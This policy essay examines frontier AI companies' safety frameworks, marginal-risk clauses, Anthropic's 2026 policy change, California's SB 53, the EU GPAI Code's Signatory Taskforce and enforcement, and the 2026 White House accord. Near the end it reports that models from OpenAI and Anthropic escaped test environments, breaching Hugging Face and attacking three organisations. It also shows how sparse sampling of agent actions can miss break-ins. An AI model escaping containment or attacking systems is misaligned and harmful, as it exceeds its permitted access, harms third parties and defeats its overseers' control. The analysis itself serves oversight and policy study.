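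Companies often refer to a five-level security scale from RAND, an American research organisation. Level 5 is meant to stop the best state hackers, and RAND considers it impossible at present. In April 2026 DeepMind moved its standard for misuse risks to a level it calls 2+, which adds protection against insiders and well-funded criminals, according to the summary *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. In May 2025, by contrast, Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from its own level 3 security standard, the same month it first applied its level 3 safeguards to a model. It reasoned that the danger came mainly from large numbers of users getting past a released model's safeguards, and that few employees would be able to steal a model.

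Some companies have loosened their conditions for stopping. In its earlier framework, Meta promised that "we will stop development" if a model reached the critical threshold and it could not reduce the risk. In the matching sentence of the 2026 version, Meta promises only the measures in an accompanying table, although it also says it will develop or release such a model once it has validated safeguards, which still implies waiting. Anthropic changed its position more openly in February 2026, after METR's count.

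Stopping conditions can still have an effect. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, a model in development, had reached its "Critical" cyber threshold. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards for such a model during development as well as before release. The company paused the internal work on Astra that did not yet meet its stricter security rules. The pause was partial, and OpenAI imposed and defined it itself, but without a threshold that applied during development, staff would have had no agreed reason to pause anything.

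Outside review is the element where the companies' actual commitments fall furthest short of what its inclusion suggests. OpenAI brings in outside testers if it decides that a release warrants them, and then only "when available and feasible". Anthropic must obtain an outside review of its risk report only when the report covers a model that can automate or dramatically speed up AI research and the public version omits important information, though its trustees can also ask for one. The reviewers may have no financial interest in Anthropic and may publish their disagreements. This procedure is stronger than OpenAI's, but it applies to fewer cases than the GPAI Code's Measure 3.5, which requires outside evaluators for all of the most advanced models on the market.

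### How the frameworks score

*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), by Stelling, Murray and colleagues at the non-profit SaferAI, scored the quality of the 12 frameworks on 65 criteria. The criteria came from established risk management in safety-critical industries and covered identifying, analysing and reducing risks, and governing the whole process. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%. In SaferAI's July 2025 ratings of five leading companies, Anthropic got 35%, OpenAI 33%, Meta 22%, Google DeepMind 20% and xAI 18%.

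The low scores partly reflect a demanding standard. An aircraft maker can estimate the chance of an engine failure from millions of flights, but AI developers have no such record for a catastrophe that has never happened. The researchers also graded public documents, and a company may do more than it publishes. One result, however, doesn't depend much on how strict the standard is. A company that adopted the best practice in the 12 frameworks on every criterion would score 52%, so the top company could gain 17 points by copying its rivals.

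The best evidence suggests that companies mostly copied the structure, vocabulary and list of dangers in each other's frameworks, rather than the strongest features. Stelling and colleagues found that almost no company had put a number on the risk it would tolerate or specified the capabilities that would make it pause development. METR found that eight of the 12 companies had conditions for halting development. Both can be true, because a company can promise to halt if risks become unmanageable without defining when that would be.

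### Marginal-risk clauses

A marginal-risk clause lets a company relax its safeguards if a competitor has released a comparably risky model. The reasoning is that a criminal who can already use the competitor's model gains little from a second one.

Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, contained only a narrow exception for an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state recklessly building AI that was about to cause a global catastrophe. In October 2024 the company added a broader exception in a footnote. If another developer passed one of the thresholds without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own safeguards, provided it acknowledged the overall danger and pressed the US government to regulate. Six months later, OpenAI put its version in the main text of its framework. The announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), summarised it as "we may adjust our requirements".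 The three companies' current clauses differ mainly in their conditions.

| Company | When it may count rivals' models | Wording | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | A rival has released a model with High or Critical capability and without comparable safeguards | "we keep our safeguards at a level more protective than the other AI developer" | Confirm the facts rigorously, announce the change, and judge that overall risk does not meaningfully rise |
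| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | Deciding whether the remaining risk of releasing a model is acceptable | "the marginal risk added by our external deployment is likely low" | One consideration in an overall judgement that the risk is acceptable |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Industry-wide risk is high and Anthropic partly relies on the comparison to proceed | "the risks unavoidably posed by other AI systems" | Publish the comparison and its advocacy for regulation; if the argument plays a major role, the board and the trustees must approve |

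OpenAI's clause has the clearest limit, because the company must remain stricter than the rival that triggered the clause. Google DeepMind may also treat its security as adequate if it matches that of similar models, so other companies' practices can directly define what is enough. Anthropic's clause sets no minimum for safeguards but makes it harder for executives to invoke it quietly. Anthropic's trustees belong to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has no financial stake in the company and helps choose its directors.

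This defence is strongest for misuse, where a company that is alone in refusing dangerous requests may also lose customers to a less careful rival. It is weaker for dangers that arise inside a company. Another developer's carelessness doesn't make it more acceptable for a company's model to sabotage safety research or be stolen by a foreign state. DeepMind's framework partly follows this distinction. It lists rivals' models as a consideration in judging whether the safeguards on a model's use are sufficient for misuse, but not for models that can automate AI research.

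Critics object that each company's exception can set off the next. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of OpenAI's clause soon after it appeared. Suppose a careless developer releases a model that creates a 10% chance of a disaster each year. Four other companies then relax their safeguards one after another, and because criminals could already use the first model, each adds only one percentage point to the risk. Each of the four can truthfully say that it added little. Together they have raised the chance from 10% to 14%, and a government that wants to reduce it must now deal with five companies instead of one.

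OpenAI's requirement to stay above its rival slows this process without stopping it. In the earlier example of testing hours, a company that tested for 800 hours could drop to 60 and still be more protective than the one that tested for 50. OpenAI's promise not to raise overall risk should prevent such a large cut, but OpenAI itself would decide whether a cut raised that risk. The trigger can also come from a developer that has signed no code, so even if a forum persuaded all its members to be careful, a less careful company outside it could still lead them to weaken their safeguards.

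### Anthropic's change of February 2026

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) described "a public commitment not to train or deploy" potentially catastrophic models without measures that kept the risk acceptable. A footnote from October 2024 had already qualified this commitment. Anthropic went further on 24 February 2026, when it replaced the policy with a third version that dropped the commitment as a general rule.

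Anthropic gave three reasons in its announcement. First, its thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing did not prove that the risk was high. It had supported a longer laboratory trial, but that result was also ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies ended. Second, governments had moved slowly, and American politics had turned against regulation. Third, one company might be unable to meet the highest safety levels alone, a point for which Anthropic cited RAND's view of level 5 security. It could have defined those levels to make compliance easy, but it thought this would defeat their purpose.

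Anthropic also makes a collective-action argument in the policy. If one company paused while others went ahead, it reasons, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

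The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what other companies do from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic promises to keep or improve its existing protections against biological and chemical weapons. It also publishes safety goals, which it describes as public targets rather than hard commitments, and a risk report every three to six months. Its promise to delay the most dangerous future models, those that could automate AI research, now depends on what competitors do.

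If Anthropic has clear evidence that it is well ahead of competitors, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with a comparable model can make that argument, it will match or exceed their safeguards, and delay if necessary. Neither promise applies in a close race with even one careless competitor, a situation Anthropic considers likely enough to prepare for. One careless developer can therefore release Anthropic from the second promise without taking part in any formal decision. The policy still allows Anthropic to pause in that case, and Anthropic writes that it would strongly consider doing so.

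A third promise works in the opposite direction. If a competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could introduce at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, though it will not necessarily delay a release to do so.

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reported that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and asked, "If Anthropic can't make the commitment, why should anyone else?" GovAI, a research centre that studies AI policy, similarly worried in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises. Anthropic's argument that pausing alone would be futile is reasonable up to a point, but the company had published its promise to pause partly so that others would make it too, and it withdrew the promise before the situation it feared had arisen.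 A commitment to pause matters only when a company has strong reasons not to pause, and rivals have now seen one withdrawn as that point approached.

Other companies have not simply followed. Two months later DeepMind raised its security standard and introduced earlier warning thresholds, and in August OpenAI paused part of its work on Astra. Meta softened the wording of one promise but extended its framework to cover loss of control over AI. So far, fears of a general collapse look too pessimistic, but nine months is a short time, and no company has yet had to hold back a finished model for long while rivals sold theirs.

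### How law fixed parts of the pattern

California was the first American state to require the frameworks by law. Its governor signed Senate Bill 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. The act requires large developers to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework. Its main duties cover companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10^26 operations. Each breach can bring a civil penalty of up to $1 million.

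The law covers most of the elements in METR's comparison. A developer must describe its thresholds, safeguards, security and use of outside evaluators, and must publish and explain any important change within 30 days. However, the law does not set the thresholds or a minimum standard for the safeguards. A company can therefore be fined for breaking an ambitious commitment but not for making a weak one and keeping it. The law also allows a marginal-risk clause if the company includes it in its framework and follows it.

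*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, defends this design. Because companies hold most of the expertise, the state lets them choose their practices, makes them disclose the evidence and checks their claims. The report treats the law as a first step that will produce the evidence for later rules, and credits it with inspiring similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. It also says California still has to settle how detailed a company's framework should be. That is the same kind of question as how many evaluators are "adequate", but California has no signatory forum to settle it. The act requires developers to describe how they incorporate "industry-consensus best practices", which gives the companies' shared opinion a role, much as the GPAI Code's glossary does.

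The GPAI Code goes further on what a framework must contain. Under Measure 4.1 of its safety chapter, signatories must define measurable risk tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one that the model has not reached. Three of the 12 companies in METR's comparison had no capability thresholds. One of them, Cohere, would have to define some if it signed the chapter and trained a model powerful enough for the chapter to apply.

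On 28 May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a single document to satisfy both California's law and the GPAI Code. It defines severe harm partly as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, figures that come from the California act. It also covers harmful manipulation, because the Code requires signatories to assess it as one of four risks. OpenAI had removed persuasion from its own framework a year earlier. The document sets out three tiers each for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, but none for manipulation. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and prefers monitoring after release to testing before it.

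Like Anthropic, OpenAI keeps this legal document separate from its voluntary framework. This lets a company promise more than the law requires without risking a fine each time it falls short, and withdraw such promises, as Anthropic did, while its legal document stays in place. The marginal-risk clauses are mostly in the voluntary documents, but a company that relied on one in Europe would still have to justify its safeguards under the Code. The AI Office has commented on such clauses, and the companies can discuss them with it in the Signatory Taskforce.

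## The EU's taskforce of companies that signed the AI code

In the Signatory Taskforce, companies that signed the GPAI Code discuss its wording with each other and with their regulator, the AI Office. The companies that published the first safety frameworks had no similar forum. The taskforce first met on 30 January 2026, six months before the AI Office could issue fines, and met three more times by the end of July.

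### Membership and rules

The taskforce's rules of procedure and list of members are in a handbook that the Commission calls the Vademecum. Werner (2026) summarizes the main points in *EU AI Office Establishes Signatory Taskforce to Guide Compliance*. Only signatories may join, and they must opt in. Most had done so by early February. The AI Office chairs the meetings and convenes them at least once a year, and members can ask for more. The Commission copied much of this from its older taskforce on online disinformation.

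Members exchange views on how to apply the Code, discuss new research and may comment on guidance that the Office is preparing. The taskforce can also hear from outsiders. It cannot bind anyone, so a company that disagrees with the others can follow its own interpretation, though the Office may not accept it.

The number of companies entitled to a seat has changed. The Commission's first list, on 1 August 2025, had 26 companies besides xAI. The newsletter *GPAI Signatory Taskforce* (2026) counted 29 signatories on 3 February 2026. By 9 September 2026 the Commission listed 21, plus xAI, which signed only the safety chapter. At least some of the fall comes from small firms such as Lawise and Virtuo Turing, which were on the first list but no longer appear.

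Many of the remaining members have little at stake in the safety chapter because they don't develop the most advanced models. These probably include Fastweb, an Italian telecoms operator, and Bria AI, which makes image generators. In the earlier example of testing hours, new members who were content with 50 hours lowered the number that the majority supported. That is less likely here, because a strict reading places no burden on companies like Fastweb. They also have no strong reason to push for a strict reading, so the few developers it affects will probably dominate the discussion.

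Meta is not on the taskforce because it did not sign the code. No large Chinese developer, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, was on the September list, although China produces the best openly downloadable models. Even a taskforce that worked perfectly would therefore raise minimum standards for only part of the market.

Members adopted the rules by consensus, but they disagreed about whether inviting an outside expert should require a simple majority, a two-thirds majority or unanimity. If all 22 companies on the September list were members, 11 could block an invitation under a simple majority, eight under a two-thirds rule and one under unanimity.

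The rule for inviting outside experts matters because only developers and officials otherwise attend the taskforce's meetings. An outside expert may be the only person there who knows that a common practice doesn't work and has no commercial reason to keep quiet about it. A unanimity rule would let the company with the most to lose keep that expert out. The harm would be limited, though, because the AI Office can and does consult experts elsewhere without the members' approval.

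### The meetings of 2026

On 13 March the taskforce discussed two measures in the Copyright chapter. Measure 1.4 requires signatories to use "appropriate and proportionate technical safeguards" to stop their models from unlawfully reproducing protected works, and to forbid infringing uses in their terms. Measure 1.5 requires a contact point for rights holders and a way for them to complain, and signatories promise to deal with complaints within a reasonable time. If a novelist complains to two companies that their models can recite a chapter of her book, one might reply in a week and the other in six months, and it is unclear from the measure whether the second reply is late.

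On 27 March the taskforce discussed the Safety and Security chapter, including harmful manipulation and joint forecasts of risk. It also heard talks from two outside groups, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make and test predictions, and Transluce, a non-profit laboratory that builds tools for examining how AI models behave.

Harmful manipulation means using a model to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers, such as through deception or personalised messages. It is one of the four risks that the safety chapter requires signatories to assess, but most companies' own frameworks leave it out. The taskforce can help here because all the companies need assessment methods and none has an established low standard to defend. The danger is that the first test they find convenient becomes best practice because there is no other.

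The fourth meeting, on 17 July, covered three topics, according to *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* by CADE, a civil society project on digital policy. The AI Office first explained how companies could analyse the use of a released model as part of the monitoring that Measure 3.5 requires. The Code lists many possible methods, such as bug bounties and anonymous reporting channels, but does not specify which are enough.

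Usage data can reveal dangerous behavior that testing before release misses. Suppose a model does something dangerous in one conversation out of 100,000. A company that runs 5,000 test conversations before release has about a 5% chance of seeing the problem. If the released model has a million conversations a day, the problem will occur about ten times a day, and a company that looks for it in the right way should find it within a week.

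A company can do usage analysis only for models that run on its own computers, or on those of a partner that shares the data. Mistral AI and Pleias also publish models for people to download and run themselves, and the developer cannot see those conversations. If "adequate monitoring" came to mean usage analysis, these companies would struggle to comply however careful they were. A strict reading can shut out a rival, as the makers of boiler valves showed, but a forum that includes both kinds of company is at least likely to notice the problem.

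The Office then turned to marginal-risk clauses, which several companies had already put in their frameworks. It said signatories should use them only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards. Of the published subjects, this is the one where the Office most clearly used its position as chair to raise the standard. But it did not define "exceptional" or "appropriate", and if careless competitors become the norm, companies will be able to use the clauses most of the time. Google DeepMind's framework seems hardest to reconcile with the Office's position, because it lists rivals' models among the ordinary considerations in a release decision.

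The last topic was Measure 1.3 of the Copyright chapter, which covers web crawlers, the programs that collect training data from websites. A site's owner can use a file called robots.txt to tell crawlers which pages to leave alone. Signatories must let rights holders find out which crawlers they use and how these treat robots.txt, and must publish what else they do to respect an owner's refusal. The Office mostly went through what the text already requires. That may still be useful, since a company that has misread a clear rule can correct itself without any bargaining.

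The July meeting ended with a discussion of how to organise future ones. The Commission does not appear to have published anything about a later meeting, although the months since have been the busiest in the Code's history. The taskforce may have met without publicity, or the Office may have been busy enforcing the Act. Under the rules, the Office need not call another meeting until 2027.

### One item in detail: joint forecasts

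The forecasts discussed on 27 March show how far the taskforce can develop a shared reading of the code. Measure 1.1 of the safety chapter requires a company's framework to estimate when the company expects to have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier any of its models has reached. For example, a company whose models can already help a novice with some steps of making a weapon would estimate when one will help with the next tier's more dangerous tasks. The estimate can be a range of dates or a set of probabilities, and the company must explain its assumptions. It may also take into account "aggregate forecasts, surveys, and other estimates produced with other providers".

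The word "may" makes joint forecasting optional. The Code does not specify who would run it, which questions it would cover or how a company should weigh the result against its own estimate. The taskforce discussed how signatories might produce forecasts together, and members asked how often they would have to do it and what it would mean for compliance.

Combining forecasts has a mathematical advantage. Suppose five companies estimate the chance that a model will reach a certain tier within a year at 10%, 20%, 30%, 60% and 80%, for an average of 40%. Forecasters often grade predictions with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event occurred, 0 if it did not). Lower scores are better.

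| Forecast | Score if the tier is reached | Score if it is not |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.81 | 0.01 |
| 20% | 0.64 | 0.04 |
| 30% | 0.49 | 0.09 |
| 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| 80% | 0.04 | 0.64 |
| Average score of the five companies | 0.428 | 0.228 |
| Score of the combined 40% forecast | 0.36 | 0.16 |

The combined forecast beats the average company by 0.068 whatever the outcome, because the gain always equals the variance of the forecasts, a measure of how far apart they are. If all five companies forecast 20%, combining their forecasts would gain nothing. AI companies read the same research and use many of the same tests, so their forecasts may be wrong in the same direction, and averaging would not correct that shared error.

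The best single forecast is still more accurate than the combined one. If the tier is reached, the company that said 80% was nearly right, and a regulator who saw only the combined forecast of 40% would have prepared too little. That company might know something the others don't, perhaps because its own unreleased model is close to the tier. An average is therefore useful as a supplement to the companies' own estimates but not as a replacement. Measure 1.1 is consistent with this, since it lets a company take joint forecasts into account but still requires each company to make its own estimate.

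Companies also have an incentive to predict late dates, because a company that predicts an early one has to explain why its safeguards will be ready by then, while the others can wait. If the 80% company said 20% instead, the average would fall from 40% to 28%, and no outsider could tell which member had moved it. Publishing the individual forecasts would let people check them later, but it would also tell competitors roughly when each company expected its next big advance, which is the kind of exchange competition authorities worry about. The usual solution is for an independent body to collect the figures and publish only the combined result. This still needs enough participants, because if there are only two, each can work out the other's forecast from the average.

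The companies would also need to forecast the same thing, but even Anthropic's and OpenAI's biological thresholds, which are similar, are not the same. Joint forecasting might push companies towards shared definitions of their tiers, which could well be more useful than the forecasts. It could also lead a company with stricter tiers to loosen them, bringing them closer to everyone else's.

The Code partly answers the members' question about frequency. A company must reassess its framework at least every 12 months after it puts a model on the market, and sooner if it has reason to think the framework has become inadequate. A yearly joint exercise would fit that schedule but would probably be too infrequent given the speed of AI development, since a year-old forecast may predate two or three generations of models.

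Each company decides what to put in its own framework, whether or not there is a joint forecast. The AI Office then judges whether the estimate and its justification are good enough. If the Commission fines a company, the company can challenge the fine in the Court of Justice of the European Union, which makes the final decision on what the Act means and can cancel or change the fine. A company could refuse to take part in joint forecasts even if a majority of the taskforce favoured them. But if most signatories took part, one that did not would have to explain why its own method was as good.

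### Other sources of interpretation

The taskforce competes with several other sources of guidance on what the Code and the Act require. These sources differ in who takes part and how much legal weight their guidance carries.

| Source | Who takes part | Legal weight |
|---|---|---|
| Signatory Taskforce | Signatories that opt in, with the AI Office as chair | None of its own |
| Commission guidelines | The Commission, after public consultation | Not binding on courts, but they show how the Commission will apply the Act |
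| Published studies | Researchers, lawyers and workshop participants | None, though officials can rely on their reasoning |
| Scientific Panel | Independent experts | Can formally alert the AI Office to a systemic risk |
| Harmonised standards | European standards bodies, whose committees include companies | Companies that follow them can presume that they comply |

The Commission's July 2025 guidelines mainly cover who has to obey the Act. For example, a model normally counts as general-purpose if it was trained with more than 10^23 operations and can generate text, images or video. A company that modifies someone else's model generally takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. The Commission chose these thresholds after a public consultation, and the signatories had no vote on them.

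The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a legal study published on 28 October, examines Commitment 8, which covers who inside a company is responsible for systemic risk. It focuses on Measure 8.1, where it finds the greatest need for clarification. This measure requires a company to assign responsibility for overseeing how it handles risk, managing the risks themselves, supporting and monitoring that work, and providing assurance that the work is adequate. The other two measures concern money, staff and computing resources for the people with these responsibilities, and a healthy attitude to risk in the company.

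The study begins with the ordinary meaning of the words, then considers the surrounding text, related law and the purpose of the rule. It also applies general principles of EU law, including proportionality and the principle that a rule should be read so that it has a practical effect. It then compares the result with good practice in other safety-critical industries, and ends with priorities for each measure and a detailed checklist for Measure 8.1.

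A taskforce of companies would naturally start with what its members already do, and most of them are organised to release products quickly. If four of five companies had one executive both run research and monitor its risks, the members might well regard this as accepted practice. A study based on the purpose of the four roles would have to address how anyone can monitor risks that their own department creates. Because this method gives less weight to the companies' habits, it is a useful check on the kind of circular reasoning that Edelman found in American employment law.

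The weakness of such a study is that its writers may not know what is workable inside an AI company. Edelman's work also suggests a problem with checklists, since an official can more easily confirm that a company has named four people than that any of them could stop a release. Both methods would improve if the taskforce discussed the checklist and its members had to say publicly which items they would not adopt, and why.

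The AI Office has also consulted outsiders about evaluators. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* reports on a workshop about how qualified and independent these evaluators need to be. According to the Commission's *Call for participants*, the Office has since sought experts for a second workshop, on embedded evaluations, in which outside evaluators work inside a company. Neither workshop sets a number for "adequate", but both make the Office less dependent on the companies for its idea of a good evaluator.

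The Scientific Panel may become the taskforce's strongest rival. The Commission appointed its members in June 2026 in a personal capacity, so they do not represent employers. The Act created the panel, the AI Board and an Advisory Forum of outside interests, and the European Commission's *AI Board holds its tenth meeting* names these three, but not the taskforce, as the Act's governance bodies. On 23 November the panel discussed its first work on evaluations, cyber risk, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. These topics include all four risks that signatories must assess, one of which, manipulation, the companies had discussed in March.

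If the panel publishes a view on how to test for manipulation and the companies have agreed on a weaker approach, the Office will have a good reason to prefer the panel's. The panel also has more formal power than the companies, since a qualified alert from it can lead the Office to evaluate a model itself.

Harmonised standards could eventually replace the Code. Articles 53 and 55 of the Act let companies rely on a code only "until a harmonised standard is published". Companies also have a large influence in standards committees, as do national standards bodies, so a standard would not end the problem of firms interpreting their own duties. But the discussion would follow established procedures and include more kinds of participant. The outcome would also matter more, because a company that followed a weak standard would have a stronger legal defence than one that follows a weak reading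 of the Code.

### What changed in August

*The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and impose fines. Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the Commission can first ask a company for documents and information. If the answer is insufficient, or if a systemic risk needs investigating, Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate the model, with access that can extend to the source code. Article 93 then lets the Commission require changes or, in the last resort, withdrawal of the model. Before the Commission does so, the Office may begin a "structured dialogue" with the company, and the Commission can make any safeguards the company offers legally binding.

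The Commission's power to make a company's promises binding may shape the Code's meaning more than anything the taskforce does. Suppose the Office opens a case against one company over its outside evaluators, and the company promises to use at least six for every major release. Once the Commission makes that promise binding, other companies will know that six satisfied the regulator and will struggle to argue that "adequate" means two. The number would come from a dispute in which the company had a great deal to lose, and the least willing signatory would have no vote on it.

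The AI Office sent its first requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler, whose firm represents AI developers in the EU, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that supervision before August was very cooperative. The requests showed that the Office now expected companies to have their documents ready and to have signed the Code or found another way to comply. Developers of systemic-risk models received extra questions about Article 55. The Office also set up tools for complaints and for whistleblowers, and a reporting channel for firms that build on the models. These may be better sources of unwelcome facts than the taskforce, since a whistleblower can describe what a company would not volunteer in front of its rivals.

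The first serious test came in July, when OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and breached Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic reported that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. Both companies had signed the whole Code. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a summary of a Euronews report, the AI Office judged the documents they had voluntarily disclosed to be insufficient and sent requests for information. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said the requests concerned security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models.

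Measure 3.5 has two parts, outside evaluation and monitoring, and the taskforce had discussed monitoring only three months earlier. The Scientific Panel also contributed questions, after a special meeting with Virkkunen on 9 October. The European Commission says that the companies had to report every case in which a model had breached its containment, whether the breach had affected the EU, and what they had changed as a result. These questions go further than a general discussion of good practice, in which a company can simply say that it takes monitoring seriously.

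Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission may open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic in December or January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies (Stanciuc 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and both breaches happened during tests. Lawyers therefore dispute whether the Act applies, as Constantin (2026) reported in October in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. The people who spoke to Bloomberg suggested that the incidents could still show a failure to assess risk during internal research. The safety chapter is broader than the exemption seems to allow, because its signatories promise to assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life, including development. If the Act doesn't apply to such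 tests, a signatory could break the Code in a way that the Commission has no power to punish. The taskforce can't settle this, because only a court can decide the reach of the Act.

The start of enforcement probably makes companies less frank in the taskforce. Before August, a company could admit to the chair that it did not know how to monitor a certain risk and hope for help. Now the chair works for an authority that may be investigating it, and a sensible lawyer would advise the company to say less. But enforcement also gives companies more reason to follow the AI Office's view of an "adequate" safeguard, because they now risk a fine. Evidence on American air pollution, where close inspection made firms more likely to keep their promises, suggests that this benefit outweighs the lost frankness.

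The Office still has to carry out the inspections, and its evaluation unit had 36 staff as enforcement began, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. The chairs who drafted the safety chapter had wanted the Office's safety unit to have 100. Uuk (2026) noted in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* that the Commission was facing criticism in October over the pace and resources of its enforcement. A small team can investigate two companies after a scandal, but to check how 22 signatories interpret every measure, the Office will be tempted to rely on the signatories themselves.

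### Do the companies define the terms they are judged by?

Martino Lena argues in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (2026) that the Code names the steps at which companies must disclose information but lets them define what is relevant and what counts as an adequate justification. Many of these apparently technical choices are judgements about which mistakes are acceptable.

Her best example comes from OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI trains the model to refuse dangerous requests, so a refusal in a capability test doesn't show whether the model could have done the task. OpenAI counted refusals as successes, which treats the model as capable whenever there is doubt. OpenAI disclosed this cautious choice, though no rule required it to make the choice or disclose it.

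How a company counts refusals can change a result substantially. Suppose a model faces 100 dangerous tasks, completes 40, refuses 30 and fails 30. A company that counts refusals as successes reports 70%, one that leaves them out reports 57% (40 of 70), and one that counts them as failures reports 40%. If a risk tier begins at 50%, the first two companies would place the model in that tier and the third would not. All three could describe their method accurately and say that they followed the Code.

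A taskforce could agree on how to count refusals. If the members adopted OpenAI's method, the minimum standard would rise. They could also accept all three methods as reasonable, which would give the third company the industry's approval. Martino Lena wants the AI Office to keep a public list of the points where companies make such judgements. Each company would have to state and justify its choice at each point, so the Office could see which company was the outlier. She does not ask the Office to choose the right answer, because technology moves too fast for fixed standards. A lax choice would therefore be visible but not forbidden. The proposal seems modest and sensible, but it depends on the Office having enough staff to read the answers.

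Defenders of the taskforce can point out that, unlike a trade association such as the Frontier Model Forum, it has a public authority as its chair. In July the chair took a stricter line on marginal-risk clauses than some companies' frameworks do, and no member could prevent it. But the chair relies on the members for most of the technical facts, which limits its independence.

The taskforce cannot make binding decisions, so companies cannot use it to vote themselves an exemption. But the Code's glossary ties best practice to what developers accept. If all the companies leave a meeting with the same idea of how much monitoring is enough, they can cite it as common practice without a vote.

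Third, the taskforce's comments on guidance do not replace the Office's public consultations. Academics and civil society groups can still comment on a draft, as they did on the Code. This protects the public well when the Office writes guidance, but much less when the companies and the Office reach an understanding in a meeting without writing anything others could comment on. Outsiders may also comment too late, since members can influence a draft before the public sees it.

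On balance, the criticism describes a risk more than a proven result. The published record contains one clear case of the chair pressing for a stricter reading and none of members obtaining a laxer one, but it would probably look the same if they had. The Vademecum provides for high-level summaries, subject to commercial confidentiality. Such summaries cannot show which company resisted, what it offered instead or whether the Office gave way. They also cannot show what the companies did afterwards, which determines the minimum standard in practice.

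The Office could provide better evidence without publishing anyone's secrets. Each year, it could report the lowest and median number of outside evaluators that signatories used, and the lowest and median time those evaluators had, without naming any company. If both the lowest and median figures rose after the taskforce discussed evaluators, the taskforce would deserve some credit. If the lowest rose but the median fell, that would suggest that careful companies had cut back to the shared standard.

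The Commission's second code under the same Act may eventually offer a comparison. It covers the marking and labelling of AI-generated content, such as deepfakes, and helps companies meet transparency duties that began to apply on 2 August 2026. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reports that more than 180 organisations had signed it by 31 July, over eight times as many as were on the GPAI Code's list in September. The Commission does not appear to have set up a similar taskforce for them. With so many members, a consensus rule would be almost unworkable, and there would hardly be time to hear everyone in a single meeting. The lack of a forum may matter less for this code because labels are easier to check than safety tests, since anyone can look for them on an image.

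## The White House accord and other AI safety pledges of 2026

Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI all signed the GPAI Code's safety chapter. On 29 September 2026, those four companies, Meta and Nvidia signed a much shorter American document that, unlike the Code, is not backed by a law. The six companies promised to bring in outside auditors and to meet regularly to set safety standards, so they may end up writing the rules their own auditors check them against.

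### What the companies signed

President Trump published the document as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using his preferred term for AI, according to *AISN #83*, a Center for AI Safety newsletter (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). The text, about a page long, is itself titled the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Trump and a senior figure from each company signed it, including Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Zuckerberg told reporters that the company leaders had drafted the list of principles, according to *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026).

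The accord followed a series of incidents in which models from Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had got out of their test environments. It asks companies that train and deploy the most advanced models to set up four layers of controls and audits:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its developers want) during training and deployment. The controls must also ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
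2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An "independent external auditor or evaluator" makes its own assessment of whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of these people and ensures that the company fixes what they find.

In the second and third layers, the internal team and the outside auditor both assess whether the controls are "operating as intended" (Free Press Journal, *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*), and the company decides what it intends. Suppose a company intends to review a random 1% of what its AI agents do, and its agents break into ten outside systems in a year. The company has only about a 10% chance of seeing any of the ten break-ins. An auditor who found that staff had reviewed exactly 1% could still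 truthfully report that the control was operating as intended.

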